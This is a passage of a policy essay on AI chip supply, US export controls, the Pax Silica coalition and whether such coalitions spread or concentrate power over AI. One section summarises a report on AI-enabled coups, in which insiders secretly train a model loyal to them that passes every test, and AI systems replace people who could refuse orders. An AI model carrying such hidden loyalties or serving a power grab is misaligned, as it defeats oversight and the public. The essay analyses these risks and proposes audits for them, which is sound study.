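Counting data centres is even less useful, because a small server hall and a site with 100,000 accelerators each count as one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The same report estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers in the first table use about 6.1 million, or 36 per cent, if the two estimates are comparable. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The chips that frontier developers don't use belong to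 many owners and are already in use for other work.

### Supply, price and the choices of companies

A buyer first has to find chips for sale. World AI compute has more than tripled every year since 2022, but rapidly growing demand is putting increasing strain on the supply chain, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which tracks memory, packaging and advanced chipmaking.

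Price excludes most potential users before any official is involved. At the end of October 2026, renting an Nvidia B300, a recent accelerator, cost $7.72 an hour, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, renting 100,000 of them for 30 days would cost about $556 million. Large customers negotiate discounts, but few universities or start-ups could pay even a tenth of that.

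Companies then decide whom to supply. A chip designer with more orders than chips has good reason to favour a cloud company that orders in huge volumes years ahead. The cloud company divides its chips between its own models and its customers. Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, but outsiders know so little about the split that Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million chips. SpaceX trains its own models and now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a frontier developer may depend on a competitor for part of its compute. A small country's companies can be supplied last even if they need no licence.

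### The Diffusion Framework and what replaced it

Even when a buyer has found both the money and the chips, the United States can block the sale by refusing an export licence. In October 2023, a year after the first American controls on AI chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to some forty other countries, including the Gulf states and most of Central Asia. One aim was to stop companies from reselling chips to China.

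In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to sort every country into three tiers of access to AI chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically nothing. Each country in the middle tier had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027, and approved data-centre operators could bring in more. American cloud companies with the broadest approval would have had to keep half their AI compute at home and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The framework also controlled exports of the weights (the trained numbers) of some closed models.

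The Bureau never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Fifteen of Pax Silica's 25 signatories had been in the middle tier, which helps explain why "trusted partner" status appealed to them, although the quotas disappeared seven months before Pax Silica existed.

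No new system of tiers followed. For a year and a half exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still applied, and only in November 2026 did the Bureau formally remove the framework and settle the matter. Licensing now depends on both the destination and the buyer's headquarters:

| Buyer or destination | Requirement in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, anywhere | licence |
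| China | licence, with case-by-case review for some less advanced chips |
| Countries restricted since 2023, including Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE | licence |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | licence, except for American companies |
| Most other countries | no licence based on destination alone |

The five countries in the fourth row are new to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips there without a licence, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The rule therefore does little to limit hosting in these countries, but it gives the United States control over local ownership of chips. Microsoft, for example, can fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian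 company can.

Designing a chip at home would not avoid the rule. The Bureau also reduced the ways a designer from a country on the licence list can show a manufacturer such as TSMC that an advanced chip is not restricted. A Singaporean company that designs its own accelerator may therefore need American approval before having it made in Taiwan.

China has gained a narrow legal route to some advanced American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau began to review licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, exports must not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.

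### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. Export law applied to goods, software and technology that crossed a border, and a customer who logged in to a foreign server received none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

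The new rule, in force since 19 November, keeps that principle for small amounts of compute. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

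"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 / 16,000, or about 750 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about a month on 100,000 similar chips, but more than ten years on 750. The rule therefore also affects Chinese companies that rent compute to train smaller models or serve their users.

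An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau adds up the compute of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, which needs fast links between chips, but could work for answering users' questions.

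The rule also covers chips that companies exported earlier. If a data centre starts providing that much compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they face future export restrictions. The Bureau decides case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

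Enforcement depends heavily on host countries, which may not know who is using the chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling because they lacked proper records of chip customers. The Bureau has said countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law.

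### The effect on Moonshot and the bills in Congress

Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This suggests that Moonshot relies on foreign data centres for much of its training. But the estimate is for a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Existing providers still have until February to apply for licences, and the Bureau may grant some.

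It is also hard to separate the rule's effect from that of American developers' improved defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI, a rival of Moonshot, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but was late, partly because of those defenses. The compute restrictions could now push the release into 2027. Meanwhile Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Chinese developers can make up for some of the missing compute with better designs, though they would presumably do better still if they also had more compute.

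Congress could make the controls more permanent. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, and sent it to the Senate. The act would put control of remote access into law, whereas a future administration could withdraw the Bureau's rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Framework. Other bills would require chips to verify their location or let Congress block some chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. A few weeks later the Bureau adopted a similar priority for chips that also go to China. Any bill that both chambers have not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

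### What membership did and what bilateral deals did

The Pax Silica texts contain no commitment to supply chips. The *Pax Silica Declaration* promises to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access, but it specifies no licences, quotas or delivery dates. The AI Opportunity Statement concerns regulation and the wider use of AI.

Membership could still help in practice if American officials treated members better. The following cases suggest that they have not done so in any consistent way:

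| Country | Pax Silica | Destination licence needed | Main recent source of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | January 2026 | yes | agreement with the United States, May 2025 |
| Qatar | January 2026 | yes | state investment |
| India | February 2026 | no | end of the Diffusion Framework, foreign cloud investment |
| Philippines | April 2026 | no | the open market |
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | yes | agreement with Nvidia, November 2025 |
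| Singapore | founding member | yes, except for American companies | its position as a data-centre hub |
| Malaysia | not a member | yes, except for American companies | foreign data centres in Johor |

The UAE has gained the most, and it did so before it joined. In May 2025 it agreed to an AI partnership with the United States and announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size, the campus would have over two and a half times the power that all of OpenAI's compute used at the end of 2025. Under the preliminary terms, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but only a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company. American companies would get the rest, so the UAE would host most of the campus's compute without owning it.

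In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents each, about a seventh of what SpaceXAI used. Both authorisations came from bilateral deals. The UAE later joined Pax Silica, but Saudi Arabia has not. The National reports that when Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, spoke of American cooperation with the UAE on AI in March 2026, he pointed to the bilateral partnership.

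Qatar joined in the same week as the UAE but had no comparable chip authorisation, and membership did not exempt it from licensing. In December 2025 its state AI company announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the investment firm Brookfield.

India regained unrestricted access when the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Framework, nine months before India signed the Declaration. A joint trade statement in early February 2026, about two weeks before the signing, already envisaged more trade in graphics processors. India's remaining problem is scale. By late 2025 its government had arranged for about 38,000 AI chips, which Indian developers could rent at subsidised prices. These are useful for research and smaller models, but amount to no more than a few per cent of what a leading American developer has. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised much larger data centres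 in India, which they will own.

The Philippines needs no licence either, and mainly lacks capital and cheap, reliable electricity. Membership has brought it a plan for an industrial zone, which may attract factories and perhaps data centres but reserves no chips for Filipino developers. Kazakhstan announced an agreement worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips seven months before it joined Pax Silica, and as a member it still needs American licences for them.

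Singapore and Malaysia offer the best test of whether membership affects access to compute, because they are neighbours with closely connected data-centre industries and only Singapore is a member. On 15 November 2026, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other governments. The Bureau announced the new rule the same day, and it put both countries on the same list with the same exemption for American companies. Officials evidently gave more weight to the risk of diversion than to membership.

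A few cases can't show whether membership affects access to compute. Officials may take membership into account when they review a particular application, and they publish few of those decisions. Pax Silica is also only a year old, and it can take longer than that to get a data centre running after an authorisation.

### Wider access or conditional access

Supporters of a coalition can argue that it widens access by increasing supply. The Carnegie Endowment points out that grid capacity, permits and local opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States. Partners with spare electricity could host data centres that America can't build quickly enough, and reserve some of the compute for their own developers. This argument is strong for the Gulf, which has energy and capital, though the war with Iran in 2026 showed that data centres there face a military risk. It is less convincing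 for chips, because world compute was already more than tripling every year without Pax Silica, whose members have not yet agreed on any joint programme to produce more memory or packaging.

The case also rests on trust. An American official who fears that chips will end up in China may approve more of them for a country that checks its customers and shares its shipping records. The UAE's experience supports this. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The Emirati government later promised to align its security rules with American ones, and large authorisations followed. But the UAE earned this trust through bilateral commitments, and the Declaration does not require members to make similar ones.

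Those same commitments support the critics' claim that access depends on political alignment. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. A State Department representative defended the June 2026 block on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models, and added that Pax Silica was built on the same mix of promoting and protecting American technology. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the resulting dilemma for Southeast Asian governments, which must decide how closely to align their technology with either power while also preventing illegal resale.

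However, alignment with the United States doesn't reliably bring access. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025 under American pressure, and its officers later intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Three weeks after that report, Malaysian companies faced a new licence requirement. The United States had grounds for concern, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

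Excluding some customers can also widen access for others. By 24 November, five days after the remote-access rule took effect, the hourly rental price of a B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The fall in price is what one would expect if Chinese companies were giving up capacity, though prices move for many reasons and a month is a short time. Lower prices benefit anyone still allowed to rent, whether or not their country belongs to a coalition.

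The two arguments are compatible for the UAE, because it already needed a licence and got far more chips by accepting conditions. The bargain is worse for a country like the Philippines, which can already buy chips without a licence. Trusted-partner status would be useful to it mainly as insurance against a future American restriction, and that status did not protect Singapore from one.

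## Do coalitions spread or concentrate power over AI?

A government may join a coalition to escape Chinese pressure and end up more exposed to American pressure. Power over AI is concentrated when a few people or organisations make decisions that many others must live with and can't effectively refuse. This can happen at four levels:

| Level | Power is concentrated when | Example |
|---|---|---|
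| Among states | a few governments decide who may build or use frontier AI | American licences for AI chips |
| Among firms | a few companies own most of the compute or make parts nobody else can make | five American companies own 71 per cent of AI chips |
| Between a government and its citizens | officials can use AI in ways that courts, voters and the press can't stop | a police force that can follow everyone's movements |
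| Within a state or company | a handful of people control systems that their colleagues can't check | executives with sole access to a frontier model |

Power can spread at one level while it concentrates at another. If ten governments each gave a national company a monopoly over AI, power would be spread more evenly among states but more concentrated within each. Supply-chain coalitions are agreements between governments, so their supporters mostly think about power among states. According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, thinks the defining question is who will control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do".

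### AI-enabled coups

The smallest group that could gain power through AI is a few people inside a government or a company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the offices running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, human refusal would matter much less.

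A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the head of state alone. A developer's employees could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model might pass every test before an army adopted it. A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons far better than anyone trying to stop it.

No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The danger of exclusive access also depends on one group getting well ahead, and would be much smaller if rival developers and the legislature had comparable models. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing strong capabilities among several independent bodies, auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

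Chip supply affects this danger only slowly. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell new chips to people who had seized power, but the chips already installed would keep running. World compute has been growing so fast that after a year, a country cut off by its suppliers would have about a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. That is a serious loss, but a coup can succeed in days. Chip supply matters more before a coup, because it affects how many developers can build frontier models.

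### The argument that coalitions spread power

The argument starts from the premise that a country that refines nearly all of a mineral can put pressure on every country that needs it. China's rare-earth licences support this premise, since they stopped car production lines in Europe and the United States in 2025. However, its gallium ban shows that a very large share is not always enough.

A buyer refused by one supplier can turn to another, so new suppliers should weaken that pressure if they are independent and can expand in time. Japan's loans to the mining company Lynas produced such a supplier. Pax Silica has yet to open a refinery or a chip plant, so for now this is a stronger argument for diversification in general than for this coalition.

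The last premise is that governments under less pressure are freer to act. For instance, a Japanese government with another source of heavy rare earths could take a position on Taiwan without worrying so much about its factories. But this premise fails if the new supplier attaches its own conditions.

In August 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning dozens of countries that they would be excluded from the American-led coalition if they also joined China's. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The department had not sent the letter at the time, and Al Manassa points out that the draft was not a binding decision. Kazakhstan and Singapore still belonged to both coalitions in November, so the United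 States does not appear to have carried out the threat.

Such a rule would especially hurt Kazakhstan, which can bargain for better terms because it can sell its minerals to either power. A country that must choose one buyer loses that advantage, even if it chooses the better one. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) makes a similar case for Southeast Asia, arguing that its governments can still deal with both sides but need to organise themselves better first.

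The political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), but doubted that the United States should tie it to making countries choose between two camps. Many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and they can't be sure that President Trump's policies will last. The argument that coalitions spread power is therefore most convincing for a supplier such as an Australian refinery that sells to anyone, and least convincing for technology that comes with rules about the buyer's other partners.

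### The argument that coalitions concentrate power

Making an AI chip requires every step in the supply chain. Akimitsu draws on the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole to argue that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the products that need it. A veto holder is a state or firm that can stop others from obtaining AI chips because it alone controls a necessary step.

Suppose chips need design software from the United States, lithography machines from the Netherlands, fabrication in Taiwan and refined minerals from China, and each country is the only source of its part. Any of the four can stop production. If new refineries then open elsewhere, China still sells minerals but can no longer stop production, while the other three countries still can.

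The effect on prices follows from a model that the French economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838, using copper and zinc, which are both needed to make brass. Let buyers want 100 − P chips when the total price of a chip is P. Each veto holder has no costs and sets its own price p without consulting the others, so it earns p × (100 − P). If it raises its price, it earns more on each chip but sells fewer, and it does best when p = 100 − P. With n veto holders charging the same price, P = np, which gives:

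p = 100 / (n + 1)

The table also covers the case in which the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan set a single price as a bloc. Once China's minerals are replaceable, competition drives their price down to cost, which is zero here.

| Who sets prices separately | Total price of a chip | Chips sold | Earnings of each price-setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four countries | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| the three, with China replaceable | 75 | 25 | 625 |
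| the bloc and China | 67 | 33 | 1,111 |
| the bloc alone, with China replaceable | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

When China loses its veto, each remaining veto holder earns 56 per cent more, and buyers get a quarter more chips at a lower price. Each veto holder sets a high price without counting the sales the others lose as a result, so buyers pay less when there are fewer veto holders. Akimitsu cites a related result from the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than a single integrated firm.

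In this example, chips are cheapest and most plentiful when a single bloc controls everything. This may help explain why countries want to join a coalition that could increase American power over them. A government that mainly wants affordable chips can be better off with one dominant supplier it gets along with than with four it has to satisfy separately.

The result changes if veto holders refuse customers for political reasons. Suppose each of the four has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a particular country, independently of the others. The country's chance of getting chips is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If China loses its veto, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. But China's veto may have been restraining the United States, which suspended its Affiliates Rule in 2025 in exchange for a pause in Chinese mineral controls. If the United States became twice as likely to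 refuse because it no longer feared losing minerals, the country's chance would fall to about 65 per cent, slightly below the original 66 per cent.

The example exaggerates China's veto over AI chips, because many of the minerals China refines go into the equipment around the processor and into cars, batteries and weapons. The threat to those industries still affected American chip policy. The example is more realistic about the other countries, and the result depends mostly on whether they decide for themselves or follow the United States.

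### Whether American allies can use their vetoes

One reply is that the United States can't dominate a supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because any of these four governments could in principle refuse to cooperate. The new American chip plants need ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals, and American accelerators need South Korean memory.

Some of them have used their positions without American permission. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, officially for security reasons but during a dispute over wartime forced labour. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the limits within days. Neither government was trying to change American policy.

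A veto would be much harder to use against the United States. ASML gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from its own plant in San Diego, so a Dutch refusal to supply Arizona could quickly hurt the company. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence.

American law also reaches some of the allies' steps in the supply chain. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea. It introduced a similar rule for foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from that rule because they had their own controls, but South Korea and Taiwan were not. A government could keep its own say over exports by adopting a policy close to the American one.

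The Dutch case shows the strength and limits of an ally's veto, because the Netherlands delayed and narrowed American policy on chipmaking exports to China and kept the licensing decisions in The Hague, but didn't reverse the policy. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government didn't renew a licence for ASML to send an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. The United States then wanted limits on some older machines, but Dutch licensing rules didn't come into force until September 2023, and ASML could continue some deliveries until the end of that year. Chinese customers still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The United States had meanwhile restricted two further models under its own law, and in September 2024 the Dutch government brought them under Dutch licensing.

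These vetoes therefore limit what the United States can do to China, at least for a few years. There is much less evidence that they limit what the United States can do to the allies. Singapore's new licence requirements suggest the same for smaller members.

The allies could achieve more together. If the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments refused jointly, the United States could not quickly replace any of their steps in the supply chain. But each relies on American protection or American customers, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. Pax Silica gives them a forum, but the United States is always present and usually presides. Helberg said at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, that the coalition brings together countries with advanced chipmaking industries. These members' vetoes would carry some weight if the United States had to consult them before restricting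 their companies, but the *Pax Silica Declaration* does not require this.

### European autonomy

European critics raised this concern before the EU signed the Declaration in June 2026, fearing that the Declaration could reduce the EU's independence in export controls and semiconductor policy. Supporters expected more secure supplies. In the Netherlands, which has stayed out, some officials and companies worried that further restrictions on sales to China would hurt ASML. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported in mid-November that the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden were expected to sign the San Francisco text within days, but more than a week later it still had only ten signatories.

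The European Commission expects membership to serve Europe's "tech sovereignty". It signed shortly after adopting a package of measures for that purpose, including a second Chips Act to make Europe's semiconductor supply more resilient. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), Helberg instead wants to promote "innovation sovereignty", and thinks "digital sovereignty", a term used in the UN's Global Digital Compact, would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments.

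This is in tension with the coalition's purpose. A second rare-earth refinery is also a duplicate, and governments want one in case the first stops selling to them. Pax Silica thus encourages members to duplicate Chinese supply, while its leading official discourages them from duplicating American supply.

Helberg could fairly reply that duplication is expensive and that American suppliers are more trustworthy than Chinese ones. But Clayton and colleagues found that diversification is most valuable for inputs that one country almost completely controls. AI accelerators are such an input, since Nvidia and most of its main competitors are American.

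The United States could also cut off access, as the June block on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models showed. Helberg did not answer a question from The National about Anthropic, but said officials had managed the release of advanced models carefully so that America's friends would not come under attack. That may be a good reason, but European users had no say in the decision.

### The New Clark City dispute

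The Philippines is a weaker member with a more concrete project. The State Department announced the coalition's first infrastructure project on the day the Philippines joined Pax Silica, in April 2026. The project is an economic security zone of about 16 square kilometres for chips, electronics and AI in New Clark City, north of Manila.

The expected benefits presented at a Philippine Senate hearing in August were about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. In the institute's analysis, Karl Ragas argues that the zone could also improve Philippine security. If it becomes important to the supply chain, the United States and its allies will have more reason to keep the surrounding sea lanes open, and the Philippines can use this to get firmer defence commitments in its dispute with China. This is a serious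 argument that a coalition can give a small state more power, but it depends on companies building the factories.

The dispute over who would govern the zone began on 18 May, when Helberg visited the site. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency that develops former military bases, said the United States had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for diplomatic immunity for its personnel, and that the Philippine government had refused. A week later Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity. He wrote that his earlier remarks had been taken out of context and that the aim was to give investors legal certainty. A State Department spokesperson later declined to address the difference between the two accounts.

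The dispute matters because American law in the zone would have moved power from Philippine courts and lawmakers to foreign ones. If Bingcang's account is accurate, the Philippines also showed that a small member can refuse a major American demand without losing its project, though it had less to refuse if Helberg's account is the accurate one. Philippine officials say the zone will remain subject to Philippine law.

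Farmers, fishers, environmental groups, scientists and left-wing legislators have opposed the zone. Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas, a farmers' organisation, called it a "massive sellout" that would speed up the loss of farmland. A coalition of scientists and technologists objected that the country might go on supplying raw materials while the valuable work stayed abroad. Maxwell, citing the New York Times, reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project. They fear that it will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and strain water and electricity supplies.

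Government estimates put the zone's possible water use at up to 90 million litres a day, enough for the homes of 600,000 people at 150 litres each. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade undersecretary, replied that companies in the zone would have to pay for the social costs of their projects and would get no extra subsidies to cover them. Such payments can compensate farmers for lost income but can't easily replace a dry well or ancestral land.

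In November, tens of thousands of people protested as Southeast Asian leaders and President Trump came to the Philippines for a summit. Police used force against demonstrators. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, said mass arrests had raised their number from 551 to 857 in one day.

The zone may well give the Philippine state more power, but it could also mean that the government and foreign companies decide together what happens to the land of people who live there. Local consent would have to come through Philippine law, because the Declaration contains no procedure for it.

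### China's charge of an exclusive bloc

China's government objects that the coalition is exclusive. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* goes further and accuses the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. In the same newspaper, *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (张, 2026) argues that a few countries should not be able to grant participation in AI governance as a privilege.

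The State Department had answered this charge when it launched Pax Silica. A spokesperson described it as a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*. Cooperation on refining can fit that description. A new gallium plant gives its buyers a more secure supply and doesn't stop China from producing gallium. China loses some sales and much of its leverage, but few other countries would consider that unjust.

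The draft letter of August is harder to reconcile with it. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the United States hoped that forcing countries to choose would deprive China of resources for building the most advanced AI. That is isolation in the ordinary sense of the word. The declarations that coalition members have signed don't require it, so China's charge is stronger against the plan in the letter than against the declarations.

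China's own conduct also undermines its complaint. Its Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned the American rule on rented chips as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026). Yet China's suspended rare-earth rule of October 2025 would also have applied to trade between other countries. Both powers want to control what third countries do with goods that depend on them.

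Excluding China could also spread power among more states over time. 张 cites an Associated Press report from June that American export controls have helped Chinese chip companies grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China. If China eventually builds every step at home, American, Dutch and Taiwanese vetoes will no longer work against it, and other countries will have a second place to buy chips. Power among states would then be less concentrated than under a single dominant bloc, though two equal blocs would still score 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. A country that depended on either bloc might be no freer than before.

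### Which companies gain

The coalition can make the supply chain more secure and still leave the same companies in charge. In the price example, removing the mineral veto raised the earnings of everyone who still had a veto. Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies each have one.

Nvidia benefits when more countries can buy its chips and build data centres around them. It loses sales when the United States bars it from selling its best products in China, so it has less to gain from Pax Silica if technology security plays a larger role in the coalition. The coalition has no programme to create a competitor to Nvidia.

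TSMC gains little from cheaper minerals but a good deal from protection against a cut-off in their supply. Government subsidies for its overseas plants also help it but don't give its customers another supplier.

Cloud companies have the clearest advantage, but it comes more from American export rules and bilateral deals than from Pax Silica. The licence exemption in Singapore and Malaysia and the chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates both favour American owners over local ones. A partner country can therefore host far more compute while Americans own a larger share of it and ownership remains at least as concentrated.

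A few foreign companies gain as well. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* lists the data-centre builder G42, its unit Core42 and the AI investor MGX among the members of the Emirati delegation in June 2026. Their place in the delegation, which smaller Emirati companies did not have, gives them direct access to officials who approve chip exports and to governments that might become customers.

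Economic power of this kind can become political power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to influence politics, and that the company can then use its influence to protect its market. A coalition could strengthen this loop, because a government that describes a company as strategic has a reason not to break it up.

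But governments can also overpower companies. The National reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to remove protections from its technology. Anthropic's refusal is the kind of check on government that Davidson and colleagues want to preserve, but the government was able to punish the company for it. That check would be weaker in a country with only one frontier developer, because the government would need to win over only one company.

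### What the coalition texts leave out

The *Pax Silica Declaration* treats large companies mainly as a resource. Its signatories want to mobilise "strategic companies" from their economies. They also want to defend "fair competition", but the unfair practices they name are overcapacity and dumping. They make no commitment on mergers, a firm's share of compute, or cloud companies that supply their own competitors. They also set no limits on how governments may use AI on their own citizens.

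The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, officially the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, comes a little closer. The signatories again endorse "fair competition", and they want to lower barriers to entry, expand access to compute, and support both open and closed models. These aims could help small firms compete with large ones, but the signatories propose no measures to achieve them. They also plan to export a joint AI "stack", most likely made up of established companies' products. They mention the rule of law once, as a shared value.

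According to Maxwell's account of the San Francisco Declaration, governments intend to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from hostile outsiders who might gain a military advantage and foreign governments that might use economic coercion. The commitments Maxwell lists don't address the danger that a head of state might use a domestic AI system against the legislature.

Supporters can reasonably say that a supply-chain coalition isn't meant to do everything. Members already have competition authorities and constitutions, and a text that also covered surveillance and elections might have attracted far fewer signatures, especially in a coalition that includes Gulf monarchies. But the June signatories took a position on domestic rules when they endorsed a "pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI, and they could have added a sentence about checks on those who control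 AI.

Some safeguards would fit the coalition's existing work. The San Francisco signatories plan a working group on adopting advanced AI. The group could ask members to buy military and police systems from more than one developer and to let independent auditors test those systems for hidden loyalties. Buying from more than one developer would also make members less dependent on any single American company.

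## Chip supply concentration as a means of governing frontier AI

Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips it needs. It relies on the same narrow supply chain that gives a few governments and companies so much power. Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI development could start with the few plants and companies that make AI chips. Pax Silica and similar coalitions want to widen parts of that chain, so they might make frontier AI harder to govern.

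### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern, partly because large amounts of it are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws over 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and outsiders who find one still don't know which models it trains.

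Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Access to a published algorithm is much harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable too, since officials can count chips and look up their speed, while a research team's talent is harder to measure.

A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a few factories, which is far easier than searching the world for them later. A rule that binds a handful of sellers reaches almost every large buyer. Supply is also slow to expand. A buyer refused by the existing chipmakers can't quickly build its own plant, because EUV lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

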